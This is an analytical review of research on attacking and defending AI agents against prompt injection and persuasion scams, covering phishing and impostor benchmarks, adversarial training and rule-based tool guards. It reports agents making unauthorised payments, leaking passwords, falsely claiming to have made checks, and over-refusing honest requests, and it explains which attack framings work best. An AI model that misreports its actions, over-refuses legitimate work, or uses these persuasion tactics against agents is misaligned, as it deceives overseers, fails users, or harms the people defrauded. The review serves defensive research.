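If attackers and defenders both keep improving, an agent's safety depends partly on which side improves faster. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, from Google DeepMind, has the most useful data on this because it tests successive Gemini models as both attackers and defenders. The table shows the share of scenarios in which a group of attacking agents succeeded within 150 tries.

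| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Newer models generally defended better. When each model attacked itself, the attacks succeeded 83% of the time for the oldest model and 13% for the newest, so on this evidence defence has improved faster than attack.

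An agent that isn't updated does much worse as attackers improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost in 27% of scenarios to an attacker of its own generation and in 66% to Gemini 4 Argon, even though Argon had no more tries. A developer who tested Gemini 3.8 Flash against the best attacker available at its release would have had a reasonably accurate loss rate, but a single new model would have made that figure obsolete.

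More tries also helped the attacker. With up to 320 tries, Gemini 4 Argon as attacker beat itself as defender in 34% of scenarios, so it had weaknesses despite its perfect record against the older attackers.

These results do not show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, since the Gemini models differ in many other ways. The tests also ran without Google's separate protections. The attackers only had to get the agent to take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, and an agent might be more reluctant to do something obviously dangerous.

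The DeepMind team also looked at why Gemini 4 Argon was the better attacker. Its agents checked one another's progress more often and concentrated sooner on promising approaches. They were also better at wording injections to avoid suspicion and at making the planted action look like a step the user's task required.

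## Agents deceived by persuasion rather than by planted commands

Persuasion attacks are harder to train against than planted commands because the message may contain nothing unusual, and the right response can depend on facts the agent has to check elsewhere.

### When the message alone cannot settle the answer

Suppose an email agent receives 100 requests for an access key, all worded alike and mentioning a current project. Real contractors sent 95 of them and impostors sent five. An agent that goes only by the text must treat them all the same way, so it either gives the key to five impostors or refuses 95 legitimate requests. Training on more such messages will not help. The agent needs information from outside the message, which it might get by calling the contractor on a number the user already had.

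To protect an agent from persuasion, the developer has to teach it when to check a request and what counts as confirmation. Marking the sender as untrusted, the usual defense against planted commands, is not enough, because an agent that ignored every outside request could not help real contractors.

Agents often fail to use facts they already have. In the AgentBait tests by Wu and colleagues, each of 500 tasks gave the agent some background and a goal, then led it to a web page containing a lure. Some lures contradicted the background, such as a notice that an account was frozen when the agent had been told it was in good standing. The requested action could conflict with the user's goal, go somewhat beyond it or match it. The table gives average success rates across the five agents.

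| | Action conflicts with the goal | Action goes beyond the goal | Action matches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure contradicts known facts | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Lure fits known facts | 55.4% | 75.2% | Not an attack |

Contradicting the facts lowered the attacker's success rate by only two or three percentage points. Fitting the user's goal mattered far more. In a smaller experiment with a course registration form, agents took an extra step 78.4% of the time when the page said it was needed to finish registering for that course, and 55.0% of the time without that explanation. The figures are consistent with only 12 tries for each combination of agent and wording, but all five agents complied more often with the explanation.

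The agents' existing safeguards also protected sensitive data much better than permissions. Lures designed to obtain sensitive data, such as card numbers, succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those designed to obtain permissions, such as camera access. All five agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so these rates probably overstate the danger to current agents.

Wu and colleagues then added a separate module that compared each page with the known facts and each planned action with the user's request. It cut the attacks' success rates by up to 78.1% on average without retraining, so the agents must have had enough information to stop many of them.

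### Phishing emails tuned to each agent

In AgentPhishing, the email benchmark by Tan and colleagues, six agents made no mistakes on old phishing emails. Four of them did much worse once PhishOpt, the benchmark's automated attacker, tuned new emails to each agent. The table shows how the agents handled newly written emails before and after tuning.

| Agent | Caught before | Caught after | Complied before | Complied after |
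|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 91.7% | 0% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45.5% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure after tuning is based on 11 or 12 phishing emails, so a single email changes it by eight or nine percentage points. GPT-5.4's 9.1% compliance means it complied with one email out of 11. The figures also come from the best-scoring batch in up to 25 rounds of tuning, and that batch's score was probably due in part to luck. Neither problem could explain Qwen's collapse, but the smaller differences between agents are uncertain.

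The evidence for Claude Sonnet 5 is stronger than the evidence for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Tan and colleagues tested them on emails tuned against other agents, Sonnet still caught every email and never complied. Gemini caught only 63.6% of the emails tuned against Qwen and complied with 18.2%. The search for attacks on Gemini had therefore missed some that worked. Similarly, some automated attacks on Gemini 2.0 did worse than attacks developed against another version of the model.

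Tan and colleagues also wrote one general set of instructions for generating phishing emails and tested the emails on nine more agents. Five agents, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, each caught at least 10 of the 11 phishing emails. The other four each caught at most one and complied with at least five. GPT-5.6 caught all 11 but also reported five of the nine legitimate emails in the batch as phishing. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 11 and reported only one legitimate email, though it drafted an unsafe reply to one of the phishing emails.

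### Familiar and unfamiliar pressure

The tuned emails that succeeded tended to present the request as part of work already under way. Tan and colleagues tested whether this framing mattered by changing it in the general instructions and trying the new emails on two agents.

| Framing of the emails | Caught by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Caught by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with appeals to existing work | 66.7% | 25.0% |
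| Appeals to existing work removed | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Authority and urgency instead | 100% | 100% |

Neither agent complied with any of the emails that used authority and urgency, pressure tactics that security courses have warned about for decades. The contractor's request for an access key uses neither tactic.

Other experiments also found that appeals to continuity work well. Of the five lures Wu and colleagues tested, an extra step in the user's task succeeded most often (76.0%) and urgency least often (62.6%). *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) combined persuasion with planted commands. Appeals to consistency accounted for 17.9% of its successful attacks, just behind appeals to what other people do, at 18.1%. Boots found that citing an earlier agreement greatly increased unauthorised requests, while claiming authority made no measurable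 difference. The authority test could not have shown an increase, because the small model already made the unauthorised request every time without the claim.

These results fit the idea that agents rely on familiar warning signs, but they do not show that training caused the reliance. Tan and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after training on authority and urgency scams. An urgent demand for a password may also be better evidence of fraud than a calm one, in which case a sensible agent would notice it without special training. Forged identities worked 75.8% of the time on Wu and colleagues' older agents, almost as often as extra steps did. If newer agents have since learned to resist false authority but not false continuity, that would support the idea, though newer models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

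### Spotting the scam after falling for it

An AI agent may recognise a scam too late. The password company 1Password tested agents with SCAM, a benchmark of 30 workplace scenarios in which agents have an inbox, a browser and a password vault. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, describes a case in which the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to open a shared document. The agent followed a link to a fake login page, took the user's password from the vault and submitted it before warning that the web address was fake.

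Opus 4.6 still had the best average safety score of the eight models, 92%, and the worst score was 35%. Adding about 1,200 words of general security guidance, including a rule to examine web addresses before visiting them, raised every model's score to between 95% and 99%. On the shared-document scenario, the average score rose from 13% to 100%.

The models evidently had most of the knowledge they needed but did not apply it at the right moment. Training them only to label messages as safe or dangerous could therefore improve a skill they already had without fixing the failure. Training on whole tasks, with a penalty when the agent acts before checking, would address the failure more directly.

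The size of the improvement is less certain. 1Password wrote both the guidance and the scenarios, and the scenarios did not change in response to the guidance. Meller also gives two totals for critical failures, 65 falling to 2 and 287 falling to 10, though both are reductions of about 97%.

### Long conversations with an impostor

In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 as an attacker posing as a relative, colleague or official. It sent a personal agent many messages, typically starting with a small request and building up to large ones. In one scenario, a supposed mother first asks for $50 for hospital parking, and later for hundreds of dollars and a password. The attacker could only send messages, so any payment was the agent's own decision. An attack counted as a success if the agent made an unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information.

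The benchmark has 320 tasks at four levels of difficulty, half in Chinese and half in English. They cover eight areas of life, such as payments, work and travel. The tasks are based on real fraud cases and were written with advice from anti-fraud specialists.

| Level | What the attacker knows | What happens when the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Relatives and other sources answer truthfully |
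| 2 | Names and basic facts | Relatives and other sources answer truthfully |
| 3 | Detailed records, such as recent payments | Nobody is reachable |
| 4 | Detailed records, such as recent payments | Accomplices confirm the attacker's story |

On the Chinese tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B. On the English tasks, which did not include GPT-6, they ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The models also ranked differently in the two languages. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than against Gemini 3.1 in Chinese (18.1% and 52.5%), but more often in English (43.1% and 38.8%). The two sets of tasks have different scenarios and social conventions, so language may not be the only cause, but a developer who tested in one language could not safely assume the same result in another.

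Success rates jumped at level 3, which He et al. attribute to the loss of any way to check. But attackers at level 3 also know much more and make five to eight requests instead of one to three, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking.

### Checking, and claiming to have checked

SEA's standard instructions told every agent to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel, but the 11 untrained models made only about 14.5% of the possible checks on the Chinese tasks. DeepSeek-v4 made the most, 31.6%, and still lost 75.0% of the tasks. In one level 4 conversation, it contacted all five available sources, accomplices confirmed the attacker's story, and it sent $6,550 in six payments. Training an agent to check therefore helps only if it also learns which sources an attacker could control.

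More information can even make matters worse. Boots gave a small model details of where each report came from, but these did not show whether the model was allowed to act on the report, and its rate of unauthorised requests rose from 47.5% to 76.3%. The rate fell to 15.0% when the model instead received validated evidence and instructions to compare each action with what the user had permitted.

Agents also claimed to have done things they had not done. He et al. counted these false claims, such as an agent saying it had called the police when it had not. Over the 160 Chinese tasks, the totals ranged from 54 for GPT-6 to 287 for Gemini 3.1. A joint test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes also found that agents' claims did not always match their actions (Singapore AISI, 2026).

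He and colleagues argue that false claims make some agents look safer than they are. But SEA measures attack success from records of what each agent did, so a false claim cannot make a successful attack count as a failed one. Some false claims might be attempts to put off the impostor. On legitimate requests, no model made more than six false claims in 40 tasks, although the models may have had fewer occasions to make them in those conversations.

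False claims of having made a check are more dangerous in training. If a developer rewards an agent for replies that sound careful, the agent can earn the reward by falsely saying that it has phoned the user's mother. Adding five security rules to GLM-5's instructions cut attack success from 61.8% to 36.9% and raised the rate of real checks from 15.3% to 31.8%, but false claims also rose, from 187 to 221. A developer would need the tool records to tell real checks from false claims.

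### Whether resistance to injection carries over

Developers have put far more effort into making agents resist planted commands than into making them resist persuasion, so it matters whether agents that resist commands also resist persuasion. He and colleagues repeated their tests with commands added to the impostor's messages. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Chinese, persuasion only | Chinese, with injection | English, persuasion only | English, with injection |
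|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |

The added commands helped attackers against GPT-5.4 but hurt them against Opus 4.6. He et al. think Opus recognised the commands and became more suspicious of the whole conversation. If so, an attacker does better against Opus by leaving out the known trick, and a test that used only planted commands would miss much of Opus's weakness.

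GPT-5.4's result is surprising because OpenAI had been training its models on injections since GPT-5.2. The setting may explain part of it. OpenAI's automated attacker mostly planted text in tool results and files, whereas the impostor in SEA talks directly to the agent, so the agent may give its commands more weight.

He and colleagues conclude that resistance to persuasion and resistance to injection are independent abilities. Their evidence shows that a model can be much better at one than the other, but not that the two are fully independent. They tested injection only in combination with persuasion, so they have no separate measure of resistance to injection. To find out how much resistance transfers, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on injections and another on persuasion, then test both copies on both kinds of attack.

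Chen and colleagues came closest to the first half of that experiment when they trained a model to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted. After training, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time on a demanding set of agent tasks. The rate was higher, at 12.3%, for injections whose goal closely resembled the user's own task, but this was down from 58.8% before training. The method still relied on untrusted text being labeled correctly, and a convincing impostor's message may not be.

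### Training against an impostor that learns

META-SEA, the training method by He and colleagues, is a direct attempt to train an agent against persuasion. It starts with 48 scams written by GPT-5.4, half in Chinese and half in English, and repeats these steps:

1. GPT-5.4 plays the impostor against the agent, Qwen3-8B, in SEA's simulated apps.
2. It studies the conversation, rewrites the scam to make it more effective, and adds what it learned to a set of notes for later attacks.
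3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent. Each check earns a reward and each dangerous action a penalty, and the agent gains 1 point at the end if the attack failed or loses 0.5 if it succeeded.

Unlike the attacker in *AgentSafeEvo*, this one has fixed weights, so it improves only through its notes and the rewritten scams. To discourage over-refusal, two legitimate requests are mixed in for every three attacks.

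On the human-written Chinese tasks, which He and colleagues kept out of training, attack success fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and on the English tasks it fell from 90.0% to 41.3%. The average loss on a Chinese task dropped from 3,536 to 562 yuan, and false claims fell from 120 to 37 even though the training did not penalise them. Rewarding the agent's actions apparently also made its statements more accurate.

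Training cut the impostor's success rate on the Chinese tasks from 86.2% to 51.3% when the impostor added planted commands. That is a large improvement, but adding the commands now raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, compared with about two before training. Learning to resist persuasion therefore protected the agent less against the commands than against persuasion.

GPT-5.4 played the impostor in both training and testing, and both used the same simulated apps, so these results do not show how the agent would fare against a different impostor. Without planted commands, the trained agent still lost more than twice as many Chinese tasks as GPT-5.4 or GPT-6, but it did about as well as GPT-5.4 on the English tasks. When the impostor added commands, the trained agent did better than GPT-5.4 in both languages.

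He and colleagues tested variations of the method on 40 of the Chinese tasks, where the agent trained with the standard version lost 40.0%. The agent lost 52.5% when a weaker model played the attacker in training, and 62.5% with neither rewritten scams nor accumulated notes. Rewarding the agent only at the end of each conversation raised losses to 47.5% and cut its checks from 25.2% to 14.2%, so the agent seems to have learned to check as well as to refuse from rewards for individual steps.

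More training did not keep lowering attack success, which fell from 72.5% after the first round to 40.0% after the fifth, then rose to 45.0% after the seventh, while checks became less frequent. The agent may have started to overfit to its 48 scams, as image classifiers did when they trained too long on the same pictures. But the rise is only two tasks out of 40, and repeated runs of other small tests had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so it could easily be chance.

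### Results on honest requests

He and colleagues also tested for over-refusal, using reasonable requests from real contacts whose stories checked out. The table covers the 40 Chinese requests.

| Model | Completed | Completed after checking | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B with META-SEA | 87.5% | 77.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with security rules | 27.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
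| GLM-5 with security rules | 90.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |

With the security rules, GPT-5.4 fell for only 0.6% of the Chinese scams but refused more than half of the honest requests. META-SEA made Qwen3-8B much more careful and left it useful. GLM-5 did about as well with five extra rules and no training. Written instructions alone did little for Qwen3-8B, and the best ones from an automated search lowered its losses only to 73.8%.

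The honest requests were easier to handle because the agent could always confirm them. The test did not include a real emergency in which nobody answers the phone. An agent that learned to refuse any request it could not confirm would therefore do well in the test, even though it would handle such an emergency badly.

### What machine-written scams leave out

Writing a scam by hand takes about an hour, so developers would like language models to write their training data. He and colleagues asked three models to write attack tasks, given only an area of life and a difficulty level. Against the untrained Qwen3-8B, the best set succeeded 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the human-written tasks. At difficulty level 4 the gap was wider, with success rates of 30% and 94.9%.

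The machine-written scams often asked for implausibly large sums at once, mentioned facts that were not in the user's records, or lacked emotional appeal. A developer who tested Qwen3-8B on them would have concluded that it resisted most scams. An agent trained on them could learn to reject scams by spotting these mistakes, which a competent human scammer would not make.

Yet META-SEA also trained its agent on machine-written scams, and the agent improved greatly on the human-written ones. This seems to be because GPT-5.4 rewrote its scams after seeing how the agent responded. Removing both the rewriting and the notes eliminated much of the improvement. PhishOpt likewise turned machine-written emails that Qwen3.7-Plus usually caught into ones the model never caught, and GPT-Red learned to forge a trusted identity after practising on a simulation.

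Machine-written data can therefore be useful for training if the attacker that writes it learns from its failures. Human-written attacks remain important for testing because they can expose gaps the attacker never explored. He and colleagues did not train an agent on human-written scams for comparison, so it is unclear how many of META-SEA's remaining failures better training data would prevent.

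## Speed of repair, cost of attack and limits on what an agent may do

Attackers with enough tries have beaten nearly every trained agent that researchers have tested thoroughly. The training may still be worthwhile, because fewer criminals will attempt a scam that takes a week to develop than one that takes a minute. On this view, training succeeds if it increases the time and money an attack takes faster than attackers' resources grow.

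### What one success costs

If every attempt has the same chance of working, the average cost of a success is:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success per attempt

Suppose an attempt to deceive an email agent costs 10 cents and works 10% of the time, so a success costs $1 on average. Training that cuts the success rate to 0.1% raises that cost to $100. An attacker who makes $20 from each success gives up, but one who makes $5,000 carries on. If cheaper models later cut the cost of an attempt to a tenth of a cent, a success costs $1 again, although the agent has not changed.

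The argument holds only if training raises the cost of a successful attack faster than the price of each attempt falls, and if attackers have to pay that cost repeatedly because they can't reuse one message that works.

There is good evidence that training makes attacks take more effort. For example, it more than doubled the median number of queries needed to break Meta's Llama model. The effort needed also varies widely between targets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The last column shows what would happen if each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success.

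| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Expected from a constant 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

After 100 attempts the attacker still failed more than a third of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than the average suggests. A criminal who will take any victim can look for easy ones, but one who wants a particular company's files may have to spend far more or never get in.

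### How attack and defence scale

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computing power. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers, one of which sorted spam from legitimate mail. The attacks added a short string of text to make the classifier give the wrong answer. In each round of adversarial training, they computed 200 new attacks on the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

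They then worked out how much computing an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trained for longer. The results roughly follow this pattern:

attack computing = k × (training computing)^s

Howe and colleagues found that s was below 1 for every model size they studied, which favours the attacker. If s were 0.5, the defender would have to quadruple the training to double the computing an attack needs. But k was higher for larger models. They conclude that if this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computing than defending it.

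The pattern describes how fast the attacker's and defender's computing needs grow, but the starting amounts matter too. In one test on the spam task, attacking a single message took a millionth of the computing used to train the model originally. Adversarial training cut the success rate of such attacks from 50% to under 10%, and took only ten times as much computing as one attack. The defender does this training once, while this attacker has to run a new attack for each message. The defender loses that advantage if a single attack works on many messages.

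Resistance also depended on where in the message the attack appeared. Howe and colleagues trained the models on attacks at the end of a message. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the attack came slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted attacks at the beginning.

These were mostly classifiers, and far smaller than today's agents. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) takes a similar approach to newer chat models, measuring the computing needed to make them answer harmful requests. It likewise finds that size alone does not reliably make a model more robust, while extra computing predictably helps the attacker. Some later stages of training made models easier to break, which the paper attributes partly to overfitting to a fixed set of examples that contained few attacks.

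For agents, the closest evidence is Google DeepMind's experiment with groups of attacking agents. Newer models generally held up against attackers of their own generation, while an unchanged model did much worse against newer attackers. The second premise therefore seems to hold only when developers keep updating their agents.

### Repairing a defence from a few attacks

An attacker who finds a message that works can reuse or sell it, which spreads the effort of finding it over many victims. How long the message keeps working depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds.

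In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can repair after seeing one example of each attack. For each of six jailbreak strategies, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the observed example that made other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained a separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the main model. Averaged over three main models, new attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, and modified versions of those strategies succeeded 93.6% less often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

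Training the classifier on the imitations as well as the observed examples cut the success rate of attacks of both kinds from about 12% to 1.3%. Another defence, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, did almost as well against the same strategies but, like hand-written spam rules, did much worse against modified ones.

This is encouraging, but the modified attacks were easier to stop than those a real attacker would try next. Peng and colleagues chose the modifications themselves, such as replacing a simple letter cipher with Morse code, and nobody searched for a way past the repaired classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the repair system might design attacks to exploit it.

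*JailbreaksOverTime*, the 2025 study of dated prompts, later showed that weekly retraining can keep up with jailbreaks that real people wrote, as long as the jailbreaks change gradually. Both studies repaired a classifier that screens prompts, so they don't show how well a developer could repair an agent's own judgement about whom to trust.

### Developers' results from one release to the next

OpenAI has published the most useful series of tests. Wallace and colleagues tested each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 with the same attacker (GPT-Red), the same scenarios and roughly the same reasoning effort. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every release. The tests left out the other protections in OpenAI's products, so attacks on a real product should succeed less often.

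The tests stayed the same, but the comparison favours GPT-5.6 because GPT-Red had trained only against earlier models. A fair comparison would require training a new attacker against each release for the same length of time. The series also does not cover the later GPT-6 models. Yin and colleagues' attacker did much worse against GPT-6 Luna than against GPT-5.6 Luna, but it had trained only against the older model, so that comparison also favours the newer one.

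When Google tested Gemini 2.5 by replaying old injections, the model looked much safer than it was against new ones. The later DeepMind experiment avoided this problem by searching for new attacks on every model, with the same number of tries for each. In that experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash was far more resistant than 3.6 Flash, but 3.8 Flash was about as vulnerable as 3.7, so developers cannot count on each release being an improvement.

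Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 come from an outside company's attacker working on coding tasks, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's to decide whose model is safer. But Anthropic gives success rates for several numbers of attempts, so readers can estimate an attacker's costs, which they could not do from a single percentage.

### Old attacks at higher speed

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none were novel (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

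These attackers were breaking into networks, not deceiving agents, so the finding is only indirect evidence. Still, it suggests that many attackers first use better tools to repeat what already works. If scammers who target agents do the same, an agent trained on known deceptions will resist much of what it meets. Similarly, old spam tricks were still common years after filters had learned to catch them.

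Attackers' persistence weakens this argument. Installing a security update can remove a software flaw for good, whereas training only makes a deception less likely to work, and a tireless attacker can keep trying. Johnson quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who says that when an AI model refuses to help, attackers can start a new session and try again. Other analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly write new malicious software for each target. Defenders then have fewer repeated attacks to learn from.

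Attackers may also have relied on old weaknesses only because so many were still unfixed. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which nobody had planted a flaw. If attackers can get models like these, they will depend less on known weaknesses.

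Defenders also have AI, but they may benefit from it less than attackers at first. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, says defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

### Do agents share the advantages of spam filters?

Spam filters stayed useful for years even though spammers found ways around all of them. Email agents have some of the advantages that made this possible, but not the most important one.

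Spam filter makers had millions of users who labelled the filters' failures, since anyone who finds spam in the inbox can see that the filter missed it. But if an email causes an agent to forward a file, the user may never open that email. The tool records include the forwarding, but somebody has to recognise that the agent should not have done it. In the contractor example, the company may find out only when the real contractor says he never asked for a key.

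Agent developers have a source of labels that early filter makers lacked. In a simulated inbox, software can check whether the agent sent a password outside the company, so an automated attacker can produce thousands of correctly labelled failures before any customer is harmed. These examples cover only the tricks the automated attacker finds.

Agents take longer to update than spam filters. Wallace and colleagues describe hardening every OpenAI production model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 over about six months. That is fast for models of that size, but Microsoft needed only about an hour to train a spam filter. A developer can retrain a small screening classifier much sooner than a full model, as Peng and colleagues did, and use it as protection until the next model is ready.

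Spammers also had to send enormous numbers of messages, which gave filters many copies to learn from. Scammers who send the same message to every agent they can find give defenders the same advantage, but a scammer who wants one company's access key can practise in private and send a single message. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to spot the practice. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the AI hacking tools the NCSC observed were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warns that later tools may be stealthier.

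The biggest difference is that a deceived agent can do far more damage than a missed spam message. Repairing the agent after an attack protects only later victims. Peng and colleagues say that rapid repair, their own method, suits failures that each do little harm and may not be enough where one bad output can do serious damage.

A developer can make an attack unprofitable by limiting what the agent can do. In the earlier example, an attacker would pay $100 for a success worth $5,000. If the agent can never pay a new recipient more than $50, the same attack loses money, even though the agent is just as easy to fool.

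### Fixed rules outside the model

Some developers assume that the model will sometimes be deceived and put ordinary software between the model and its tools. The software checks each action against fixed rules, which apply regardless of what an email contains.

CaMeL, one of the best-known systems of this kind, works out a plan from the user's request alone. If the user asks the agent to forward this month's invoice from a supplier to the accounts department, the plan is to search the mail, pick out the invoice, and send it to accounts. A separate program carries out the plan. Emails can supply the invoice but cannot add a step, so a request for an access key in an email has no effect. Each piece of data also has a label recording where it came from and who may receive it, which the program checks before sending anything.

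Narisetty and colleagues summarise the published results. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent without it, and no attack of the kind CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL also made the model read and write almost three times as much text. Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, cut the attack success rate on the same benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%.

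The quality of the rules matters a great deal. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built four sets of rules and counted how many of 33 working attacks each would let through.

| What the rules check | Attacks let through |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent may use this tool | 27 of 33 |
| Also the details of the action, such as the recipient | 18 of 33 |
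| The same details, with protection against disguised addresses and similar tricks | 6 of 33 |
| Whether this particular task needs this action, and whether it would leak confidential data | 1 of 33 |

Aljumaily and colleagues then tried the strictest rules with two small Qwen models. The attacks fooled the models in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the rules let the attacker's action through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. They also tested a defence without rules, which marked untrusted text for the model and added a detector. With this defence, the smaller model obeyed 12% of attacks and the larger one none, so it worked better than the rules for the larger model. These attacks were fixed in advance, so the result does not show how the detector would do against an adaptive attacker, whereas rules of this kind do not weaken when the model becomes easier to fool.

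### What the rules cannot cover

Rules can check whether an action is allowed, but usually not whether its content is true. If a scammer sends a convincing fake invoice, an agent following CaMeL's plan will still forward it to accounts. Aljumaily and colleagues measured this gap by simulating a model that always obeys the attacker. The strictest rules blocked every severe action, but the attacker still achieved something unauthorised in 23% of episodes, such as writing a false report or putting a phishing link in an email that the agent was allowed to send. Their scoring treats these actions as minor because it rates the tool and not the content, although a false report about a safety fault could do more harm than a deleted file.

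Persuasion attacks exploit the same gap. A rule against sending access keys outside the company would stop the impostor in the contractor example, but it would also stop the agent from helping real contractors. If the company made an exception for addresses it had already confirmed, the agent could help them, but it could also send keys to a scammer who had broken into a contractor's mailbox without breaking the rule.

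The labels can also be wrong. Most of these systems treat everything the user types as trusted, so text that a user pastes from a scam email gets the same authority as the user's own instructions. Narisetty and colleagues also find that the systems are generally better at blocking harmful actions than at preventing indirect leaks of information.

Asking a person to approve risky actions protects less when the agent can ask repeatedly. A reviewer who misses one harmful request in ten has a 93% chance of approving at least one of 25 such requests. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, a deceived model that kept asking got severe actions approved nearly every time when a human reviewer was the only safeguard. Review worked better when strict rules were applied first, reducing the remaining harm by 62%. Limiting how many requests the agent could make in one task also helped. The reviewer's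 behaviour in these simulations was an assumption, so real results could differ.

### An untested advantage

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues warned that developers had validated rule-based systems only on static benchmarks, which had also made trained defences look strong. The warning is slightly too sweeping because, as they acknowledge, Progent's developers had tried some adaptive attacks on their own system. But no one had tested these systems independently in the way Nasr and colleagues tested 12 other defences.

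Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent on AgentDojo, with a small Qwen model as the agent. Progent cut the average success rate of the benchmark's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed to get around Progent did no better, at 2.6%. The result is promising, but the test was weak because they used one handwritten attack template and no automated search.

A stronger attacker would probably try to change the rules rather than get around them. In Progent, a language model writes the list of permissions, and an attacker who could influence that model might get a harmful action onto the list. Rules outside the agent are only a sturdier defence than training if attackers cannot deceive the person or model that writes them.

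## Tests that reveal an agent has only learned the attacks it was shown

A developer can find out what an agent has learned by testing it on attacks that each differ from its training attacks in one known way. If the agent does much worse when only the tool changes, for example, its resistance probably depends on the tool. The steps below start with changes to the existing attacks and end with new attackers, which take more time and money.

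| Step | What the agent has probably learned if it does much worse |
|---|---|
| 1. Remove near-duplicates from the test | Particular messages |
| 2. Hold out whole attack families, tools and languages | The tricks, tools or languages in its training data |
| 3. Test on attacks that appeared after the training data | The methods of one period |
| 4. Freeze the agent and train a fresh attacker against it | The weaknesses that earlier attackers happened to find |
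| 5. Use an attacker unrelated to the one used in training | One attacker's habits |
| 6. Bring in human testers who know how the developer trained it | Tricks that automated attackers tend to find |
| 7. Retest after every update, including old attacks | The newest attacks, at the expense of old ones |

The developer should also run the same tests on the version of the agent from before this training, because if an attack failed against that version too, its failure afterward isn't evidence that the training helped.

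### Cleaning and splitting the attack collection

Attack collections often contain many versions of the same message. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that more than 45% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, were nearly identical to another request in it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of jailbreaks that all contain the same request and differ mainly in the text added to the end. If a developer splits such a collection at random, near-copies end up in both the training and the test data.

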